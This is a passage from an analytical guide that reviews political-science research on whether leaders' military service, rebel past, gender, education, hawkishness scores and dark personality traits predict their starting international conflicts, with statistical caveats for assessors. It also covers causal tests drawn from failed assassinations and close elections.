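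Even 1.5 is probably an upper limit. When Horowitz, Stam and Ellis added the state's power, recent disputes and other circumstances to the model, several biographical traits stopped being statistically significant, and none met the strictest threshold they used.

The assessor should also record what the leader's service consisted of, including the dates, the unit, whether the leader was a conscript and whether anyone shot at them, rather than only whether they served or had combat experience. Wharton notes that LEAD codes Dwight Eisenhower and Lyndon Johnson as having combat experience. Eisenhower commanded the Allied armies in Europe but never fought in the front line, and Johnson's experience was a single bomber flight as an observer. The University of Pennsylvania's *Political Science Prof at Penn Explores ‘Why Leaders Fight’* gives Saddam Hussein as an example of a leader with a military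 background but no combat, although he had failed to get into Iraq's military academy and owed his general's rank to a political appointment.

Veterans are also becoming rare among leaders. Stam said in 2015 that roughly 40 percent of the leaders in the data had served in the military, but only about 6 percent of those in office then had. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a period when service was a normal part of a political career, and it may apply less well to the few veterans who govern now.

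### Former rebels

Ellis and colleagues' account of rebels combines selection with learning. Most rebellions fail, so anyone who joins one is already willing to take a large gamble. A rebel who ends up governing has also learned that large gambles can pay off.

If that were the whole explanation, rebels who had won would be the most dangerous, but the only rebel variable that Wharton lists as statistically significant in the book's leader model is having taken part in a rebellion that lost. This may be a statistical accident, because the model includes several overlapping measures of rebel experience and their effects are hard to separate. That is a reason not to assign a precise risk multiplier to former rebels.

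A rebel past also overlaps with regime type, since Colgan and Weeks traced most of the extra conflict after revolutions to personalist rule. If an assessor has already raised the estimate because nobody can remove the leader, a rebel past should raise it only a little further. The useful details are whether the leader fought or only organized, whether the movement won, and whether his old comrades can still overrule him. Nelson Mandela helped found an armed movement and spent 27 years in prison, then governed South Africa under a constitution with strong courts and a free press. His rebel past should raise the estimate less than that of a leader who came to power at the head of his own army.

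### The risk index

*Why Leaders Fight* also combines more than 30 traits into a single risk score for each leader. Horowitz, Stam and Ellis randomly split their leader-years in half, fitted a statistical model to one half, and used it to predict how likely each leader in the other half was to start a dispute. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the average is 0.17.

Wharton reproduced the scores. Ronald Reagan gets 0.66, which Stam says is among the ten highest since 1870. Josef Stalin gets 0.57, Adolf Hitler 0.53, Saddam Hussein 0.51, Vladimir Putin 0.40 and Kim Jong Il 0.37. Ayatollah Khomeini and Mao Zedong also rank high. Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Grover Cleveland, who avoided service in the American Civil War, score low.

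Wharton then asked historians to rank the ten American presidents from Truman to Clinton by their willingness to use armed force. He sent out 256 surveys and received 36 completed ones.

| President | Index score | Rank on the index | Rank by historians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronald Reagan | 0.66 | 1 | 5 |
| John F. Kennedy | 0.59 | 2 | 2 |
| Gerald Ford | 0.58 | 3 | 9 |
| Lyndon Johnson | 0.51 | 4 | 4 |
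| George H. W. Bush | 0.50 | 5 | 6 |
| Jimmy Carter | 0.48 | 6 | 10 |
| Richard Nixon | 0.47 | 7 | 1 |
| Dwight Eisenhower | 0.45 | 8 | 7 |
| Harry Truman | 0.34 | 9 | 3 |
| Bill Clinton | 0.32 | 10 | 8 |

The two rankings are almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of about 0.1, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relation. Wharton's explanation is that the historians already knew what each president had done, such as that Truman waged war in Korea and Nixon bombed Cambodia, while the index is meant to predict risk without such knowledge. This is a fair defence of the index, but it doesn't show that the index is right. Carter, who served on submarines but never saw combat, has the profile of a risky leader, and Ellis and colleagues cite him as an exception.

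All ten presidents, including Clinton, score well above the world average. The model combines a leader's biography with their time in office and the time since their state last started a dispute, so a president of a superpower that is constantly in disputes will get a high score for that reason alone. An assessor who has already adjusted the base rate for recent disputes should therefore not adjust it again with the index.

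The leader's biography adds little to the model once the state's circumstances are included. On a common measure of fit, where higher is better, the leader model scores 0.186, a model of the state's circumstances scores 0.232, and the two combined score 0.241. Wharton points out that adding 24 more variables would probably raise the score somewhat anyway.

Leaders with similar risk scores can behave very differently. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev score about the same on the index, but Kennedy started two disputes and Khrushchev started 26. Khrushchev was in power about four times as long, but his yearly rate was still more than three times Kennedy's. This difference fits Ellis and colleagues' finding that a leader's risk score matters much more in autocracies than in democracies. A high score should therefore worry an assessor more when the regime puts few constraints on its leader.

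Stam's defence of some of the surprising scores should make an assessor cautious. He says that Reagan's riskiest choice was to offer nuclear disarmament to Mikhail Gorbachev. José Figueres of Costa Rica, another high scorer, abolished his country's army, and Stam counts that as risk-taking too. He may be right, but if starting a war and disbanding the army both confirm a high score, hardly anything could contradict it. An assessor who used the score to predict whether a leader would attack a neighbour would have been wrong about Figueres.

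Records of who started a conflict can also be wrong. Serwer (2016), in *He Who Lets Slip the Dogs of War*, objects that the book's war data list Croatia's president, Franjo Tuđman, as the initiator of the Bosnian war and assign little of the blame to Serbia's Slobodan Milošević. Such errors affect the model's weights for every trait the misjudged leader had.

Wharton built a version of the index for American presidents alone, using a count of how often each used force, but the sample is so small that a coefficient can describe little more than one man. In his results, being divorced is associated with nearly twice as many uses of force, but Reagan was the only divorced president in the sample. Military service also appears to more than double the number, but Clinton was the only president who had not served.

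### Women in power

The best-known evidence on gender concerns monarchs. In *Queens* (2020), Oeindrila Dube and S. P. Harish studied 193 reigns in Europe between 1480 and 1913. Nobles may have been more willing to accept a queen in peaceful times, so simply comparing queens with kings could mislead. Dube and Harish therefore used two accidents of birth, whether the previous monarch's first child was a girl and whether that monarch had a sister. Either made a queen more likely to follow, and neither should affect war in any other way. They found that states ruled by queens were about 39 percentage points more likely to be at war in a given year than states ruled by kings.

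Other states attacked unmarried queens more often than unmarried kings, while married queens were more often the attackers than married kings. Dube and Harish suggest that married queens were better able to fight because they could put their husbands in charge of part of the government or the army, while kings rarely gave their wives such roles.

Evidence about hereditary queens is a poor basis for concluding that a woman prime minister is more warlike than a man. Queens did not have to compete for office, whereas modern politicians have to get through a selection process that may favour people who seem tough, whatever their sex. Women account for about 6 percent of leader-years in the LEAD data. Stam says they look no different from men in general, but that there are too few of them for a confident conclusion.

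He adds that there are no women among the 20 or 30 leaders who used force most gratuitously. This is weak evidence, because if each of 25 such leaders had a 6 percent chance of being a woman, the chance of finding no women would still be about 21 percent (0.94²⁵). An assessor should not adjust the estimate for gender. The assessor should, however, note whether a rival government seems to expect weakness from a woman leader, because the unmarried queens' trouble began with their neighbours.

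### Education

How long a leader studied doesn't seem to matter much. The education variables in the *Why Leaders Fight* model are not statistically significant. Wharton found that presidents with graduate education used force less, but the coding is inconsistent. Truman and Johnson both attended law school without finishing, yet only Truman is counted as having graduate education.

Where a leader studied may matter more. In *Are Western-Educated Leaders Less Prone to Initiate Militarized Disputes?* (2020), Joan Barceló examined more than 900 leaders of non-Western countries between 1947 and 2001. Those who had attended a university in a Western democracy were less likely to start disputes. Barceló attributes this to students absorbing some of the norms of the place where they study. But students who go abroad usually come from well-connected families, often in countries already friendly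 with the West, and statistical controls can't fully remove such differences.

Barceló's finding is about disputes between states, so it gives no grounds for expecting a Western-educated leader to be gentle at home. Journalists often expect a Western-educated heir to be a moderate, and many expected it of Bashar al-Assad, who had trained as an eye doctor in London before he inherited the Syrian presidency in 2000. He went on to fight a devastating war, mostly against his own population, which doesn't contradict the finding. The assessor should record the country of study, the leader's age at the time and the length of the stay, and should not treat a few years at a foreign boarding school as a university education.

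### The leader on the other side

A leader's background may matter partly because of how it compares with his opponent's. DiLorenzo and Rooney (2025), in *Leader similarity and international conflict*, compared pairs of leaders on 58 traits from LEAD for the years 1946 to 2004. They included only pairs of states with a realistic chance of fighting, which usually means neighbours or pairs with at least one major power. Leaders with more similar backgrounds were significantly less likely to have disputes with each other, both minor disputes and wars. DiLorenzo and Rooney think that people with more in common trust each other more and find each other's promises easier to believe. *Leader Similarity and International Sanctions* (2026) reports that similar leaders were also less likely to impose sanctions on each other from 1970 to 2004.

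Stam, however, thinks one kind of similarity helped in the Cuban Missile Crisis, because Kennedy and Khrushchev each recognized the other as a risk-taker and backed away. He also argues that periods in which most leaders were cautious became dangerous when a risk-taker such as Hitler exploited that caution. These are interpretations of a few famous cases, so they are much weaker evidence than the statistical result.

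Leaders with similar life histories can still go to war with each other. Meles Zenawi of Ethiopia and Isaias Afwerki of Eritrea had both left university in Addis Ababa to become guerrillas, and their movements overthrew the Ethiopian government as allies in 1991. Seven years later their countries fought a border war that killed tens of thousands of people. The DiLorenzo and Rooney result is also about whether a pair of leaders has a dispute, not which of them starts it. An assessor can compare a leader with the leaders of several possible targets to judge which target is more at risk, but the result is much less useful for judging the leader's overall tendency to attack.

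### Tests of new leaders

How a leader came to office affects how rivals treat him. Wu, Licht and Wolford (2021), in *Same as the Old Boss?*, studied states in long-running rivalries between 1918 and 2007 and described a "turnover trap". A rival doesn't know whether a new leader is willing to fight, and tries to extract concessions in case he isn't. The new leader knows that a reputation for weakness would harm him, so he acts more aggressively than an experienced leader with the same resolve would. The two sides can then escalate a dispute into a war that neither wants.

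This happened with only two kinds of new leader. One is a democratic leader from a different party or coalition than the predecessor, so rivals can't infer the new leader's intentions from the predecessor's conduct. The other is an autocrat who inherits his predecessor's supporters. Binghamton University's *Turnover test* explains that such an heir is secure enough at home to turn his attention abroad, while an autocrat who has just overthrown the old regime is busy with domestic enemies and may not last long enough to be worth testing. The danger of escalation declined the longer the new democratic leader or the autocratic heir stayed in office.

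Binghamton University gives the 2017 exchange of threats between Donald Trump and Kim Jong Un as an example. The example fits Trump, who had just replaced a president from the other party, better than Kim, who had been in power for more than five years.

Horowitz and Stam found no general relation between time in office and starting disputes. This is compatible with the turnover trap, which concerns escalation between established rivals, and only under some new leaders. An assessor should therefore record when the leader took office, whether he depends on the same supporters as his predecessor, and whether the state has an active rival. If all three indicate a trap, the assessor should raise the estimate for the leader's first years in office and lower it afterwards. The assessor should not attribute the increase to the leader's character, since a calmer person who took office in the same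 way would face the same test.

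## Measuring a leader's attitudes and personality from a distance

A leader's service record is usually public, but his attitude to force and his personality are harder to establish. Psychologists normally measure these with questionnaires and interviews, which national leaders don't submit to. *A scoping review of research literature exploring the manifestations and correlates* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025) covers 40 studies of unpleasant personality traits in politicians. Politicians themselves took part in only seven, all as candidates or local office-holders rather than national leaders.

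Other researchers assess leaders from a distance, using their biographies, speeches and interviews, or the opinions of people who have studied them. Intelligence agencies do this too. In 1943 the Office of Strategic Services, the American wartime intelligence agency, compiled a profile describing Hitler as a "neurotic psychopath". By then he had conquered much of Europe, so the profilers already knew the behaviour they were explaining, which is also a problem with much of the later research.

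### A hawkishness score for every leader

Carter and Smith (2020), in *A Framework for Measuring Leaders’ Willingness to Use Force*, gave hawkishness scores to 2,965 leaders who held office between 1875 and 2004. They treated hawkishness as a latent variable, which can't be observed directly but affects things that can. Similarly, examiners infer a student's mathematical ability from which questions the student answers correctly, allowing for how hard each question is.

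The version of the score that Carter and Smith recommend uses eleven facts about the leader's past, all from the LEAD dataset. They cover whether the leader served in the military, saw combat, served without seeing combat, made a career of the army, had a military education, fought on the winning or losing side of a war, joined a rebellion that won or lost, and came to power irregularly, for example in a coup.

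The model links each fact to hawkishness with a formula. The chance that a leader has a given trait is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(θ − α)))

where θ is the leader's hawkishness, α is how hawkish a leader has to be before the trait becomes more likely than not, and β is how sharply the chance rises around that point. For military service, α is 0.94 and β is close to 1. A leader of average hawkishness (θ = 0) therefore has a 28 percent chance of having served, and a leader with θ = 2 has a 74 percent chance.

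A computer estimates θ, each leader's position on the hawkishness scale, by looking for the values that make the recorded biographies most probable. It also uses the leader's ideology, his party's positions and an index of leadership style, where these are available. The formula alone can't establish which end of the scale is hawkish, because a reversed scale would fit the data equally well. Carter and Smith fixed the direction by giving Hitler a starting value of +1 and the Dalai Lama a starting value of −1.

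Each score comes with an estimate of its error, and the errors are large. The model assumes that true hawkishness has a standard deviation of 1, but the estimated scores have a standard deviation of only 0.66, which implies a typical error of about 0.75 (√(1 − 0.66²)). If one leader scores 0.6 and another 0.2, errors of that size mean there is only about a 65 percent chance that the first is really more hawkish.

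### What the score predicts

Miles Williams repeated Carter and Smith's test in 2026 with newer conflict data. The result, in *Leaders and War*, is about 3 percent a year for the most dovish leader and 6 percent for the most hawkish, which is the estimate used earlier for the base rate.

Few leaders are near those extremes. The scores run from −0.74 to almost 2, with the largest cluster around −0.5. If the log odds rise linearly with the score, a leader with an average score has a yearly chance of about 3.6 percent, and one who is a standard deviation more hawkish has about 4.3 percent. An assessor could therefore multiply the base rate by about 1.2 for a clearly hawkish leader, by up to 1.7 for an extreme hawk and by about 0.8 for an extreme dove. The true effect of hawkishness may be bigger, because measurement error usually weakens associations, but the assessor has only the score to work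 with.

Some of the scores look sensible, with Hitler, Mussolini, Franco and Tojo all well towards the hawkish end. Others are odd. The most hawkish leader in the data is Georgios Kondylis, a Greek general who governed for a few months in 1926 and a few weeks in 1935. The most dovish is Bill Clinton, who took the United States into NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999. Franklin Roosevelt scores as slightly more dovish than Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister remembered for appeasing Hitler, and Jimmy Carter scores as a hawk.

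The data behind the score help explain these placements. Carter and Smith had the leadership-style index for only 42 leaders, party positions for 398 and ideology for 1,199, so for most leaders the score mainly summarizes military and rebel experience. Kondylis was a career soldier who took power by force, Jimmy Carter was a naval officer, and Clinton, Franklin Roosevelt and Chamberlain never served in uniform. An assessor who has already adjusted for military service should therefore not adjust again for the hawkishness score.

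Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who studies how presidents handle crises, measured a trait that Carter and Smith's score leaves out. According to Inside Story, she asked 68 historians to rate presidents on self-monitoring, the tendency to adjust one's behaviour to the impression it makes. Bill Clinton scored highest, and Jimmy Carter, whom she counts as a dove, was among the lowest. Yarhi-Milo argues that high self-monitors are more willing to fight to avoid looking weak, which could explain why a dovish president sometimes uses force.

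### Hawks and doves under pressure

Leaders also want to stay in office, and this affects hawks and doves differently. JOP Blog's *The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation* describes a later study of crises between 1919 and 2001 by Jeff Carter, who helped create the score. Hawks were more likely than doves to start a crisis, and the gap was widest when leaders were politically secure. His explanation is that security frees hawks to do what they already wanted to do, while doves who feel safe still don't want to start a fight.

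Weeks disagrees with Chiozza and Goemans about whether well-entrenched dictators are especially dangerous. If Carter is right, the answer depends on whether the dictator is a hawk. An assessor should give a leader's hawkishness more weight when his position is secure than when he could soon lose power.

Carter also found that doves were more likely than hawks to lose office when a crisis was already likely, for instance because the state had a rival or a territorial dispute. New leaders who came to power in such conditions tended to be more hawkish than their predecessors. Hawks are therefore more likely to be in office when the situation is already dangerous. An assessor who has raised the base rate for an active territorial dispute has already counted some of the hawk's extra risk.

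### Counting words in speeches

The leadership-style index came from leaders' own words. A common method of this kind is leadership trait analysis, which the political psychologist Margaret Hermann developed. It measures seven traits, including need for power, distrust of others, and belief that one can control events.

The scoring is mechanical. For conceptual complexity, the trait of seeing shades of grey and one of the seven measured, an analyst or a computer program counts tentative words such as "possibly" and "sometimes" and absolute words such as "always" and "certainly". The score is the tentative words' share of the total, so a leader who uses 30 tentative words and 70 absolute ones scores 0.30. The analyst then compares the score with those of other leaders, because it means little by itself. Hermann preferred unscripted interviews to speeches, since a speech may show the personality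 of whoever wrote it.

Stephen Dyson used the method in 2006 to study Tony Blair's answers to foreign policy questions in the House of Commons. Blair scored high on need for power and belief in his ability to control events, and low on conceptual complexity. Dyson argued that these traits helped explain Blair's decision to join the invasion of Iraq. Dyson already knew about the invasion when he chose to study Blair. The main advantage of word counts over expert ratings is that such knowledge can't change how often a leader used a particular word.

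The disadvantage is that a leader's words also depend on the office, the audience and the language. Smith and colleagues describe a study that used first-person pronouns as a sign of narcissism and found that American presidents used more of them than Australian prime ministers. The difference might reflect personality, but it might also reflect the office, because a president holds executive power alone while a prime minister speaks for a cabinet and has more reason to say "we". Translation can also change the pronoun counts. Dictators who rarely give unscripted interviews are the hardest to score, and they are often the leaders an assessor most wants to know about.

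### Narcissistic presidents

Smith and colleagues describe only two studies that relate dark traits to international conflict. Both are by John Harden and cover the 19 American presidents from William McKinley to George W. Bush. Harden measured narcissism (an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration) using personality ratings by presidential biographers and other experts.

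In the earlier study (2021), more narcissistic presidents were more likely to start disputes with other states on their own, without allies. The three highest scorers, Theodore Roosevelt, Lyndon Johnson and Richard Nixon, started about half of all the disputes. A preliminary version of the study, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2020), suggests that such presidents prefer high-status opponents, while most leaders look for easier ones. If this holds more generally, a narcissistic leader increases the risk to a prominent rival more than to a weak neighbour.

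Harden (2023) argues in *Looking Like a Winner* that narcissistic leaders also prolong wars, because they refuse to leave until they can claim a victory. International Business Times' *Wars Last Longer Under Narcissistic US Presidents, Study Shows* gives a raw average of 613 days at war for the eight presidents with above-average narcissism and 136 days for the other eleven.

With so few presidents, though, one war can account for most of a result. The eight narcissists averaged 613 days each, or about 4,900 days in total. Johnson and Nixon fought in Vietnam from early 1965 to January 1973, which is about 2,900 days. If Harden's count includes that whole period, the Vietnam War accounts for more than half of the total. Nixon also inherited the war from Johnson, so their presidencies are hardly independent cases.

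The ratings may also be contaminated by what the experts already knew. Those who judged Johnson's personality knew he had escalated the war in Vietnam, and those who judged Nixon's knew about Watergate. Someone who thinks a president kept a war going out of vanity will probably rate him as vain, and the rating will appear to predict the war. These results are a reason to ask how a leader reacts to public humiliation, but they don't justify a multiplier.

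### The dark traits of autocrats

*The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) covers many more countries. It compares 157 candidates in 81 elections held between June 2016 and July 2019, using ratings from more than 1,800 scholars. Nai and Toros classed 14 candidates as autocrats because political and media observers often describe them that way. These include Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Viktor Orbán, Narendra Modi and Benjamin Netanyahu. The data exclude leaders of countries without competitive elections, such as China and North Korea.

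The scholars rated each candidate from 0 to 4 on several traits, including the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, psychopathy (callousness, impulsiveness and lack of remorse) and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people).

| Trait | Autocrats | Other candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.15 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.77 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.18 |
| Agreeableness | 1.17 | 1.79 |
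| Emotional stability | 1.60 | 2.26 |

Nai and Toros report that autocrats are rated 0.67 standard deviations higher on psychopathy than other candidates, but they used a shortcut formula that works only for groups of equal size. The usual calculation, with 14 autocrats and 143 other candidates, gives about 1.2. At that size, a randomly chosen autocrat would have a higher psychopathy rating than a randomly chosen other candidate about 80 percent of the time. This falls to about 70 percent when the comparison is only with other right-wing candidates.

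The raters are again the weak point. Nobody asked them which candidates were autocrats, but they had seen the same news coverage that gave the 14 their reputation. They also leaned somewhat left on average, and all 14 autocrats were on the right. This could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because there is still a gap between the autocrats and other right-wing candidates.

Ratings of individual leaders are much less reliable than the group averages. Each candidate had about six raters. They disagreed most about Italy's Matteo Salvini, with a typical spread of 1.27 points. When six raters disagree that much, their average has a margin of error of about one point in either direction, which is larger than the 0.9-point gap in psychopathy between the groups. Leaders who are not autocrats can also score high. Emmanuel Macron, whom Nai and Toros did not class as an autocrat,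 scored above 3.5 for narcissism, as did Putin. Putin differed from the typical autocrat in having the highest emotional stability of the 14 and, according to ASCoR (2020), a relatively high score for strategic planning.

The study also didn't measure whether any of these leaders started a conflict. It is evidence about who seems to have dark traits, but showing that such leaders attack other states more often would take other evidence.

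### Dangerous personalities and advanced technology

Althaus and Baumann (2020) argue in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that leaders with very high levels of these traits, or of sadism, are among the most serious dangers of advanced technology. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had such traits, and each was responsible for millions of deaths. A similar ruler with powerful AI could do more damage. He would be more likely to ignore warning signs while his government developed it. He would also be more willing to threaten than to bargain, so confrontations would escalate more often. In the most extreme case, a dictator with obedient AI systems and the technology to avoid dying might rule permanently.

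The claim that people with dark traits are more likely to make threats is the most relevant to AI-enabled coercion, but the evidence for it comes from criminals and office workers. Althaus and Baumann cite one study in which antisocial personality disorder was more than ten times as common among convicted offenders, many of them robbers or extortionists, as in a comparison group. In another, people with dark traits more often used tactics at work such as threatening punishment. Heads of state might well behave the same way, but advisers, armies that may refuse orders, and opponents who can retaliate could restrain them.

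Althaus and Baumann say the evidence linking malevolent leaders to international conflict and similar risks is fairly weak. They also point to hindsight bias, since historians are more likely to look for signs of cruelty in leaders who caused great harm.

Judging a leader before he has done much harm is harder. Chamberlain trusted Hitler for far too long, and Harry Truman thought Stalin would keep his agreements. Althaus and Baumann expect the most dangerous people to be those with good self-control, who can hide their traits. A follow-up post, *What is malevolence?*, adds that many narcissists sincerely believe they are saving the world, so evidence that a leader has real convictions shouldn't be very reassuring. It estimates that at least 2 percent of the general population meets the criteria for psychopathy. At that rate, about four of 190 national leaders would be psychopaths even if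 politics did not attract them.

Institutions and ideology could also explain the same history. Civil war and lawlessness favour people willing to murder their rivals, and holding great power may make a person crueller. Althaus and Baumann accept that fanatical ideologies have plausibly done more harm than the personalities of individual leaders. But they point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology and did far less harm.

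That comparison roughly controls for ideology but not for institutions. Khrushchev's colleagues could remove him, whereas Stalin had killed most of the people who might have removed him. So it is unclear how much of the difference came from Stalin's character and how much from the lack of anyone to restrain him, especially since his character partly explains that lack.

Weeks argues that personalist regimes select ambitious and violent people. If she is right, the multiplier of about 1.6 for a personalist ruler already includes some of the effect of personality, and an assessor who also makes a large adjustment for psychopathy would count part of that effect twice. Dark traits deserve the most attention when a leader is still dismantling the institutions that restrain him, because the regime classification doesn't yet reflect his move toward personalist rule.

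Ordinary people in more democratic countries also report lower levels of dark personality traits, according to research described in *Dark personalities more prevalent in less democratic countries, massive study shows* (Dolan, 2025). Democracy might make people kinder, or it might last longer where people are already kind. Either way, a leader's personality may partly reflect the society he comes from.

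### Wide faces

A measure can be statistically associated with conflict and still be useless for judging one person. In *Looks that kill*, Miller (2026) studied the facial width-to-height ratio, the width of the face divided by the height of its upper part. Some evolutionary psychologists regard a high ratio as a sign of aggression. Among more than 1,700 leaders in 174 countries from 1947 to 2010, those with higher ratios were significantly more likely to start conflicts, particularly early in their time in office.

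A leader's face may reveal nothing about their character. *A Case of Evolutionary Mismatch?* reports a study of more than 1,000 business executives, including ratings from people who knew them well, that found very little evidence that facial width-to-height ratio predicts antisocial tendencies. PsyPost describes a newer analysis in which the ratio did not reliably distinguish men from women, which weakens the evolutionary theory for linking it to behavior. Face shape also varies between populations, so an apparent link between leaders' faces and aggression across countries could reflect regional differences in how often states fight.

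But suppose the association is real, and that in 8,000 leader-years, split evenly between the two groups, wide-faced leaders start a dispute in 200 (5 percent of their leader-years) and narrow-faced leaders in 160 (4 percent). A difference that large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 100, so a researcher could correctly report it as statistically significant.

Facial width is almost useless for judging a single leader, and an assessor should leave it out. Narrow-faced leaders account for 44 percent of the leader-years with a dispute. Learning that a leader has a wide face would raise the estimated chance of their starting a dispute in a given year only from 4.5 to 5 percent. That difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in the base rate, which could be anywhere from 3 to 12 percent.

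## Testing whether the leader is the cause and how well a profile predicts

Facial width predicts conflict only weakly, but even a strong predictor can mislead an assessor, because it may not be a cause. If countries turn to soldiers and hawks when a neighbour threatens them, those leaders would start more disputes than others even if their attitudes made no difference, because they would hold office when disputes were most likely. Jeff Carter found that doves tend to lose power when a crisis is already likely, which suggests that this does happen. A sceptic can go further and argue that without a particular leader, the same conditions would bring a similar person to power, who would start the same war.

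Whether the leader is a cause of the danger or a symptom of it matters much more for judging whether a different leader would make the country safer than for estimating how likely the present leader is to attack. For that estimate, a symptom is still useful evidence, provided the assessor hasn't already counted the dangerous conditions behind it.

### Whether another leader would have done the same

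In 2019, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued that Hitler's rise may have been enough to cause the Second World War but was not necessary for it. As *Leaders and War* summarizes his argument, reparations and the Great Depression had made room in Germany for a militaristic, hypernationalist government, and plenty of other people were ready to lead one.

*A Determined Man* (Mueller 2018) argues that it mattered that Hitler led Germany, because the other likely leaders had different aims. Hermann Göring hoped to dominate Europe indirectly and acquire colonies overseas. Joachim von Ribbentrop, the foreign minister, wanted an alliance with the Soviet Union against Britain. The generals and the public feared a repeat of the First World War. Hardly anyone stopped to watch when a motorized division drove through Berlin towards the Czech border in 1938.

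Most Germans wanted to overturn the Treaty of Versailles. But Byman and Pollack (2001) argue in *Let Us Now Praise Great Men* that Britain and France would have conceded most of what ordinary German nationalists were asking for, so another leader could probably have won those concessions without a general war. Senior army leaders also opposed invading France in 1940 and attacking the Soviet Union before Britain had made peace.

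This reply is more convincing about the world war than about smaller conflicts. Another nationalist chancellor might well have sent troops into the Rhineland and threatened Poland, and researchers would probably count both as disputes. He would have been much less likely to invade the Soviet Union. Perhaps conditions matter more to whether a state starts disputes and the leader matters more to how far it goes, but one case can't establish that. Byman and Pollack acknowledge that they chose "easy" cases, in which the leader's influence was obvious, and that some vain and aggressive leaders may have kept the peace and so never become known for those traits.

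Braumoeller explains conflict in terms of groups of states. He told 80,000 Hours that conflict varies across and within international orders, such as the Concert of Europe or the Soviet communist order. He may be right, but an assessor would still need to know which leaders within an order are most likely to attack.

### Assassinations that failed

To separate a leader's effect from that of circumstances, researchers look for cases in which luck decided who ruled. Dube and Harish used the sex of a monarch's first child. In *Hit or Miss?* (2007), Jones and Olken compared successful and failed assassination attempts. In 1939 Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded that would probably have killed him. Bad weather had stopped him flying, so he had to catch a train. In 1976 a grenade bounced off Idi Amin's chest and killed several bystanders.

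Jones and Olken collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004. In 251 of them the attacker used the weapon, and 59 leaders died. Countries where the leader died and countries where he survived both had the kind of trouble that leads to assassination attempts, so the main difference between them should be luck. To check this, Jones and Olken compared the two groups on eight facts about the countries and leaders before the attacks. Only population differed significantly, which is not surprising with eight comparisons.

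The leader's death had no detectable effect on whether a new war began, but it may have affected wars already in progress. In data from 1946 onwards, conflicts with fewer than 1,000 battle deaths a year were 33 percentage points more likely to intensify if the leader died. In data going back to 1875, larger wars were 25 percentage points less likely to continue if the leader died. Both results are uncertain because each fell short of statistical significance on at least one of the two tests Jones and Olken used.

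The finding about new wars is weak evidence against the leader-centred account, because it could easily arise even if leaders mattered a great deal. An assassination replaces one leader with another, who may be more or less hawkish. Over many assassinations these changes would roughly cancel out, leaving the average number of new wars about the same. Jones and Olken also combined civil wars with wars between states, and few wars of either kind begin within a year of an attack, so they could have missed a fairly large effect.

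The effects on institutions were clearer. A country was 13 percentage points more likely to become a democracy after an assassin killed an autocrat than after a failed attempt. Killing a democratic leader had no such effect. This is good evidence that individuals matter more where institutions constrain them less, although it concerns how countries are governed rather than whom they attack.

### Comparing real leaders with shuffled ones

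Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, avoid the problem of changes cancelling out by testing whether leaders differ in either direction. They first measure how closely an outcome, such as economic growth, follows the leaders' terms in office. They then shuffle the order of each country's leaders many times, keeping the length of every term, and measure the fit each time. For example, if three leaders served two, five and three years, a shuffled version might put the five-year leader first. If the real order fits better than nearly all the shuffled ones, leaders probably affect the outcome.

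The shuffling matters because even imaginary terms can seem to explain much of an outcome. When Berry and Fowler shuffled the mayors of large American cities, the imaginary terms still appeared to explain 61 percent of the variation in employment, and the real terms explained no more than expected by chance. This happens because good and bad years come in runs, and whoever is listed as mayor during a run seems to have caused it.

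National leaders' actual terms in office fitted economic growth from 1876 to 2010 better than all but 3 of 1,000 shuffled versions. Berry and Fowler estimate that leaders account for about 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries. The figure was 26 percent in the 89 countries that changed between autocracy and democracy. It was 23 percent in the 29 that were always autocracies, though that result just missed the usual threshold for significance. They detected no effect in the 35 lasting democracies, possibly because elections select leaders of similar quality.

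*Leader Value Added*, by contrast, reports that leaders with a clear effect on growth are no more common in non-democracies than in democracies. It also reports that average growth during a leader's time in office is largely useless for measuring what the leader contributed. If the same is true of conflict, a long list of disputes under one ruler may partly reflect the situation he inherited.

Growth is much easier to study this way than war, because every country has a growth figure every year, while in most years a given leader is in no dispute. Berry and Fowler also warn that their test can mislead when the outcome affects who stays in power, and leaders who lose wars tend to lose office, as Galtieri did. Their result makes it more plausible that leaders affect other national outcomes, but they did not test whether leaders affect war.

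### Close elections

Luck also largely decides who wins a nearly tied election. Countries where a right-wing candidate wins with 50.3 percent of the vote should, on average, face the same threats as countries where one loses with 49.7 percent. If the first group then starts more disputes, the likely cause is who won. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

*Is There a War Party?* (Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager, 2019) applied it to close presidential elections. Electing the right-wing candidate made states more aggressive, and electing a candidate from a challenger party made them much more likely to start disputes, particularly in the new leader's first year.

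The second result fits the turnover trap, in which rivals test a new democratic leader whose party differs from the predecessor's. It also shows a limit of the method, since a close election can establish that the winner made a difference without establishing that the winner's character was the reason. Any newcomer from the other party might have faced the same tests.

Close elections are also scarce, so estimates based on them are noisy, and a noisy estimate that reaches statistical significance is likely to overstate the effect. *No, I don't believe that claim based on regression discontinuity analysis that* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, rejects one such result, partly on grounds of common sense. In the published study it discusses, American governors who narrowly won seemed to live 5 to 10 years longer than candidates who narrowly lost, and the difference was statistically significant.

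The biggest gap for an assessor is in the evidence about personalist dictators. The cleanest evidence that leaders affect conflict comes from close elections in democracies, and personalist dictators don't win close elections. The evidence about them depends mainly on statistical controls and on comparisons like Weeks's, which followed the same pairs of states over time.

### Leader age

*Leader Age, Regime Type, and Violent International Relations* (Horowitz, McDermott and Stam, 2005) examined more than 100,000 observations of pairs of states between 1875 and 2002. It found that older leaders were generally more likely to start and escalate disputes, but that in personalist regimes the risk fell with age.

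In *Leader age and international conflict*, Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024) studied close elections between candidates with a large difference in age. When the older candidate won, the country was much less likely to engage in military conflict, which is the opposite of the general pattern. The difference in conflict was larger in well-established democracies, and in presidential systems where the president's party also controlled the legislature.

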